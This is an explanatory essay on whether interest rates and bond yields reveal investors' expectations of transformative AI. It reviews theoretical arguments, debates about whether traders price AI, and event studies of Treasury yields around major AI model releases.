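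The second answer is the weaker of the two, because an investor can expect the whole economy to boom and still worry about being left out of it. The first is more convincing because wealthy people in Maresca's 2026 model could borrow at almost no interest to buy shares that return over 20% a year. Their borrowing would push the safe rate back up unless the shares were too risky for them. Such a high equity premium is also hard to find in actual share prices. The S&P 500's dividends are about 1% of its price, so a 20% return would require dividends to grow by about 19% a year. Maresca's model is therefore more useful for showing that the link between growth and interest rates can break than for describing 2026.

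Even if workers don't fear for their wages, risk can offset most of the rise in interest rates that faster growth would cause. In Wachter and Wachter's calculation, expected but very uncertain growth of about 7% a year raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point. Under the formula with γ at 1 and no risk, raising growth from 2% to 7% would add five points.

### What would the growth consist of?

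*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a January 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents an objection by Nicholas Decker. Decker points out that growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, a future dollar buys more satisfaction than a present one. People would then save more, so falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

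Whether this follows depends on γ. Suppose everything a person buys becomes twice as good at the same price. Each dollar buys twice as much quality, but the person is also better off, so each unit of quality matters less to them. The worth of a dollar changes by a factor of

2 × 2^(−γ) = 2^(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.5, a dollar is worth 41% more and Decker is right. If γ is 1, its value doesn't change, and if γ is 2, it is worth half as much and people save less. Inflation-linked bonds weaken the objection further. When statisticians count an improvement in quality as a fall in price, the bond pays fewer dollars, so its holder doesn't get the benefit Decker describes. The objection is strongest for improvements that statisticians miss.

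Entirely new goods are a more serious problem for the interest-rate argument, because they could keep extra money valuable however rich people become. Chow and colleagues accept that a beneficial AI would not raise interest rates in that case. It also would not raise them if people cared only about how much they had compared with everyone else, because a boom that enriched everyone equally would leave them wanting money as much as before. In both cases, the fear of extinction would still raise rates, so a low yield would be evidence against expected extinction but almost no evidence about expected growth.

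### Do bond traders think about AI?

The theory describes what yields would do if investors took transformative AI into account. One reader who commented on the 2023 essay argued that they didn't. Share prices are informative because people get paid to study companies, but this reader doubted that trading firms had ever discussed how AI timelines affect interest rates, and thought the few traders who had were too small to affect rates. If the reader was right, yields did not reflect any forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

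Others found this hard to believe, given how much attention AI was getting, and noted that people at the trading firm Jane Street read the forums where these arguments appear. But another commenter said that Jane Street doesn't make interest-rate bets that could take years to pay off, so a trader there who believed the argument would have to leave and find someone willing to supply hundreds of millions of dollars.

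Chow and colleagues' main answer is that ignoring something this large would cost investors a lot of money. They estimated that if long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, investors could make about $1 trillion from US Treasury bonds alone. They also cite cases where share prices reflected facts before they became public. In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked out from a jump in lithium producers' share prices that American scientists had used lithium in the hydrogen bomb. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any official finding.

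Those successes concerned particular companies, and investors could expect to learn fairly soon whether they were right. The commenters' test case was Covid-19. American shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, almost four weeks after a post on the same forum had warned about the virus. One reader called that a clear failure by investors. Another replied that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading. That dispute is about a delay of a few weeks, whereas transformative AI might be decades away. A trader who correctly predicts it 20 years ahead could lose their job long before bond prices reflect the prediction.

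The claim that nobody in finance is thinking about AI has become harder to defend since 2023. By 2026 central bankers were debating AI's effect on interest rates, and a widely read AI scenario had helped trigger a sell-off in shares. It is still unclear how many investors with enough money to move the bond market would bet on a boom or a catastrophe rather than on somewhat faster growth.

### Borrowing as a bet

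People who think the bond market is wrong can try to profit from that view. Chow and colleagues suggest two ways to do this, and note that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds.

The first is to sell bonds short, which means borrowing and selling them, then buying them back later at a lower price if yields have risen. For small rises in yield, a bond's price falls by the rise multiplied by the bond's duration, which is roughly the average wait for its payments. Chow and colleagues therefore estimate that a fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% if yields rose by three percentage points. This rule overstates large falls, and a bond with a single payment due in 20 years would lose nearer 45%.

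A rise of three percentage points is a lot to expect, though. Under the limit given earlier, AI could raise a 30-year yield that much only if investors came to see transformative AI as about 60% likely. If they came to see it as 20% likely, the price of a 30-year bond would fall by at most 20%. A short seller might have to wait many years for that drop, and would never profit if AI killed everyone first. While waiting, the short seller would owe the interest on the borrowed bonds, and a temporary fall in yields could force them to close the position at a loss.

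Someone who shorted that fund at the end of 2022 would probably have done well. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% to 2.75% by March 2026, enough to lower the fund's price by about a fifth, though the cost of holding the position would have reduced the gain. But a trader who expected only that the Fed would keep rates high would have made the same profit, so the profit does not confirm a forecast of transformative AI.

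The second way is to borrow money and spend it now, perhaps on AI safety research. Like Yudkowsky and Colbourn, who took payment in advance for their bets, the pessimist can use the money before the predicted catastrophe. Someone who sees a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year should be willing to borrow at any interest rate below 100%. Unlike the short seller, they gain even if other investors never change their minds.

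This works only for people who can borrow cheaply for a long time. At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% after inflation. An ordinary person would pay far more, and some, like Colbourn, can't get a bank loan at all. Borrowers also run the risk that AI might neither kill them nor make them rich, but take their job. They would then owe the full debt when they could least afford it. Workers in Maresca's 2026 model save because they fear this outcome.

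## What have bond yields done when new AI models came out?

Long-term bond yields have tended to fall in the weeks around major AI releases. In the basic theory of interest rates, news of faster growth should raise them. Economists can't tell from the level of a yield how much of it comes from AI. An event study avoids part of that problem by measuring how yields change around a set of dates and averaging the changes.

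Suppose unrelated news typically moves the ten-year yield by 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points), up or down, over the weeks around a release. If the release itself lowers the yield by 10 basis points, nobody could detect that from a single case. Over 30 separate releases the unrelated moves partly cancel, and their average is typically only about

30 / √30 ≈ 5.5 basis points

which makes an effect of 10 just visible. The method fails if other important news regularly arrives at the same time as the releases.

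### Thirty releases from four companies

In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi used 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked Treasury bonds (TIPS) also fell.

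Sixteen of the 30 release dates were in 2025, and the windows around releases overlapped so much that the average trading day in the sample fell inside more than two of them. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of nearby releases. If a day is three days after one release and ten days before another, its change is the usual effect of being three days after a release, plus the usual effect of being ten days before one, plus noise. Adding up the estimated daily effects gives the total change around a typical release. This handles the overlap only if every release has the same effect, which Andrews and Farboodi accept is an imperfect assumption.

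Yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain some of this, since outside testers often have a model early. But two or three weeks is a long lead for a leak, and Polymarket's traders began to move the price on GPT-5 only four days before its release. One would also expect yields to start falling early if something other than the releases was pushing them down.

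### Could it be chance?

Andrews and Farboodi tested this in two main ways. In the permutation test, they replaced the real dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and reran the regression. They repeated this 5,000 times and counted how often the fake dates produced a result as extreme as the real ones. The test assumes that release dates within a year are as good as random, but companies influence each other's timing to some degree, as when OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within a week in November 2025.

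The time-shift test keeps the real release dates and their clustering, and shifts the record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes that daily changes in yields behave the same way throughout the period. It also needs many months of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the final eight dates.

The p-values in the table are roughly the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no connection with yields. Andrews and Farboodi corrected them for testing many maturities and two kinds of bond.

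| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which AGI looked closer | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 after which AGI looked closer | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which AGI looked further off | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 after which AGI looked further off | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

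For all 30 releases, the fall in yields over the shorter window is reasonably good evidence that the releases and yields are connected. The fall over the longer window is much weaker evidence, because unrelated news has more time to move yields. It is therefore less certain that yields stay low for six weeks than that they fall.

### When Metaculus's date moved

A new model can be better or worse than people expected. To tell which, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later between 15 trading days before each release and 15 after it. They used the more demanding of Metaculus's two AGI questions, which includes a test of robotics. The date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

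Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases. They also tended to fall more when the Metaculus date moved more. The rank correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the releases identically. Over the longer window, it dropped to 0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 30 labels are also not fully independent, because releases a few days apart share most of the same Metaculus window and usually get the same label.

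If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields barely moved around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. In another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. That probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and 0.5 points around the 13, so even the "disappointing" models may have made forecasters slightly more confident about AI in the long run. This evidence comes almost entirely from a few releases in 2022 and 2023, because the probability has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023.

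The fall in yields around the 17 releases holds up fairly well in other checks. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out, and this could have affected yields around that release date. Removing that date, or any other single release date, leaves a similar fall. Removing two or three can make the result statistically insignificant but doesn't reverse it. The fall also remains at long maturities after allowing for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. It is larger than the typical change around Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions, or the publication of inflation, jobs and retail figures.

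Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved in a clear direction around either group of releases. For Nvidia, this may only mean that good AI news can help or hurt a chip maker, as DeepSeek's model showed. It is still odd that releases had a visible effect on government bonds but hardly any on the shares of the company most exposed to AI.

### What the fall implies for growth

The interest-rate formula turns the fall into a change in beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi looked at the real rates that TIPS prices imply for years more than a decade away. These fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with ordinary dates. They found almost no sign that investors had become more uncertain about growth, which leaves two terms in the formula:

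−0.098 = γ × (change in expected growth) + (change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome)

An extreme outcome here means either human extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. If expected growth explains the whole change in yields and risk aversion (γ) is 2, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If the extreme outcome explains the whole change, its yearly probability fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per release. The extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation, though, because prices of ordinary Treasuries also changed relative to TIPS, and the chance of extinction cancels out of that ratio.

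Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in growth or 2.93 points in the yearly risk of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. The fall in growth would remove most of a normal 2% rate. The fall in risk would mean that investors in November 2022 saw at least a 2.93% yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or about 59% over 30 years, unless something between releases had raised their fears. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and treat this as a reason to consider other explanations.

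Long-term real yields fell around model releases but rose overall between the end of 2022 and early 2026, so other news more than offset those declines.

The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), found an even larger fall. It analysed 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by DeepSeek. Using simple averages over the 15 trading days on either side of each release, it found that yields on many bonds fell by nearly 12 basis points. In the model, that meant a drop of 0.21 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or about 0.1 percentage points in expected growth if γ is 2. The main results did not separate good news from bad.

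That version also showed that yields moved by their usual amounts around releases, but down more often than up. Andrews had thought any effect might reflect rising growth expectations, and called the fall "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. Repeated moves in either direction would also be strange, for the same reason as the repeated revisions to forecasts of a Mathematical Olympiad gold.

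### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the first study were closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama. Björkegren repeated the study with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones, released between late 2022 and 2025.

The 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points lower 15 trading days after the release of a closed model than 15 trading days before it. For open models, it was 11 to 15 basis points higher. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. Real yields moved in the same directions but by less, so part of the change came from expected inflation, which fell around closed releases and rose around open ones.

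Björkegren started from the problem that the first study's estimates add up to too large an effect. They imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together left long-term Treasury yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, when the average yield was about 4.25%. He calls this a puzzle, and finds that the cumulative effect is much smaller when open models are included.

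That only partly solves the puzzle. Taken at face value, his estimates imply that, in total, the 24 closed releases lowered the 30-year yield by at least 3 percentage points and the 23 open ones raised it by at least 2.5. These large effects nearly cancel, which makes the net effect small, but each is harder to believe than the 1.5 points he set out to explain.

The rise around open releases is also less certain than the fall around closed ones. In a permutation test using the median change, most of the rise was within the range that random dates produce 90% of the time. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their 2026 sample, the fall around good-news releases remained but became less significant.

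The two studies seem to disagree about whether the change in yields depends on how a release moved Metaculus's AGI date. Björkegren found no clear difference between releases that moved the date earlier and those that moved it later, but he pooled open and closed models, whose effects would offset each other. For closed models alone, his estimates also suggest that yields fell more when the date moved earlier, though they are very imprecise.

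Björkegren's result is hard to explain by AI's abilities alone, because open and closed models use much the same technology. If a better closed model makes investors expect slower growth, a better open one should too. Open models tend to be less advanced, but Björkegren found no consistent difference when he divided the releases by their Arena scores or by their distance from the leading model. The licence mattered more, which suggests that investors may care about who profits from AI or who will need to borrow to use it. Open releases may also have coincided with other news.

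### The budget explanation

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron think yields fall because investors expect AI to *raise* growth. Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. This could outweigh the usual tendency of faster growth to push interest rates up.

Their argument starts from estimates by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue but saves only $43 billion on mandatory spending. The total deficit grows by $388 billion rather than the full $529 billion difference, presumably because slower growth also lowers the interest the government pays. Faster growth should have roughly the opposite effect, because tax revenue rises with incomes, while spending on Medicare,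 the health programme for older people, depends mostly on how many people turn 65.

Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the market value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4% of the current $32.1 trillion, even after allowing for the higher interest rates that growth brings. They say yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced this in, which is consistent with a 4% gain on bonds with a duration of about six years. An extra 0.5 percentage points of growth would add $6.5 trillion to the debt's market value, and the debt would settle near 124% of GDP instead of reaching 172% by 2055.

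These figures need some caution because the post is inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives the fall in yields as 101 basis points instead of 70. It also says in one place that revenue grows by 1.07% for every 1% of GDP growth, and in another that the whole argument depends on a figure of 1.53%. If 1.07% is right, revenue grows only slightly faster than the economy, and most of the benefit comes from assuming that Congress lets spending lag behind.

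Still, the explanation requires only small changes in beliefs. The ten-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over the 15 days around each of the 17 releases that Lustig, Kung and Paron examined. If each 0.1-point rise in expected growth lowers the yield by 70 basis points, the average release had to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 points, or 0.2 points for all 17. That is far easier to believe than a loss of 1.47 points over 30 releases.

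The government might not keep the extra money. Lustig, Kung and Paron note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could cut deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that its side effects could cancel more than half of this, according to Bove (2026). *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* lists several such effects, including payments to displaced workers, higher interest costs, and a shift of income from wages to capital, which the government taxes less. In its modelling, Yale's Budget Lab also found limited benefits under current tax policy, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Some of the gain is already in the CBO's forecast, which includes 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth from AI, according to the German development bank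 KfW (2026).

Andrews and Farboodi looked for direct signs that Treasuries had become safer. The price of insurance against a US government default did not change much around the releases. If only Treasuries had become safer, the gap between their yields and those of corporate bonds should have widened after good AI news, but it didn't. Neither test is decisive. A government in trouble might let inflation shrink its debts instead of defaulting, and default insurance wouldn't cover that. Good AI news could also make companies safer, which would keep the gap narrow. But lower inflation risk can't explain the fall in real yields on TIPS, so if the budget explanation is right, other kinds of risk must also have fallen.

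### Fearful workers and rich savers

Two other explanations for the fall in yields depend on who receives the gains from AI. In one, which Maresca modelled in 2026, workers fear for their wages and buy safe bonds. In the other, AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and because they save a larger share of their income than others do, some of the extra saving goes into bonds. Andrews and Farboodi trace the second explanation to the economist Ricardo Caballero. It is more optimistic because it allows everyone's consumption to grow.

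If releases made shareholders richer at once, share prices should have risen around them. Andrews noticed modest rises in the S&P 500 in the earlier sample, according to MIT Sloan, but the 2026 tests found no clear pattern, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. The first explanation fits Björkegren's results better than the others do, because closed models may concentrate profits in a few companies, while open ones spread the benefits and could leave workers less afraid. But Farboodi said she and Andrews had no specific evidence for either inequality explanation.

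AI can also push yields up by leading companies to borrow more. In August 2026 investors told Axios (*Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition*, 2026) that technology companies' bonds were competing with long-term Treasuries for buyers. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that this competition weakens as investors come to see AI companies' debt as riskier and less like Treasuries. This effect is consistent with the event studies because companies sell bonds throughout the year, and a study of release dates would miss a gradual rise in yields between releases.

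### Attention to AI, but no date

The falls in yields around closed releases are some evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. If a new model moves the yield on a government bond, investors must be thinking about something broader than AI companies' profits, such as growth, wages or the government's budget. The falls are much weaker evidence that investors expect *transformative* AI. Under the budget explanation, investors would behave the same way if they thought each new model added about a hundredth of a percentage point to growth.

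The studies also measure only changes in beliefs. A 10-basis-point fall in yields could follow a rise in the expected chance of transformative AI from 1% to 2%, or from 40% to 41%. It could even follow a drop in that chance, depending on which explanation is right. Andrews and Farboodi had to take their AGI dates from Metaculus because bond yields don't contain any.

In principle, comparing bonds of different lengths could give a rough date for AI's economic effects. A ten-year yield is roughly the average of the one-year rates that investors expect over the decade. If news lowered the expected rates for years six to ten by 0.2 points, the ten-year yield would fall by 0.1 points and the five-year yield would stay the same. Farboodi applied this reasoning to the first study, telling MIT Sloan that the lack of large changes in short-term yields suggested effects a few years away. But in the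 2026 version, real yields fell most at short maturities around the releases that brought Metaculus's date closer. Even a clear pattern would only show when investors expect interest rates to change, which could be years before or after a company announces AGI or a model passes a particular test.
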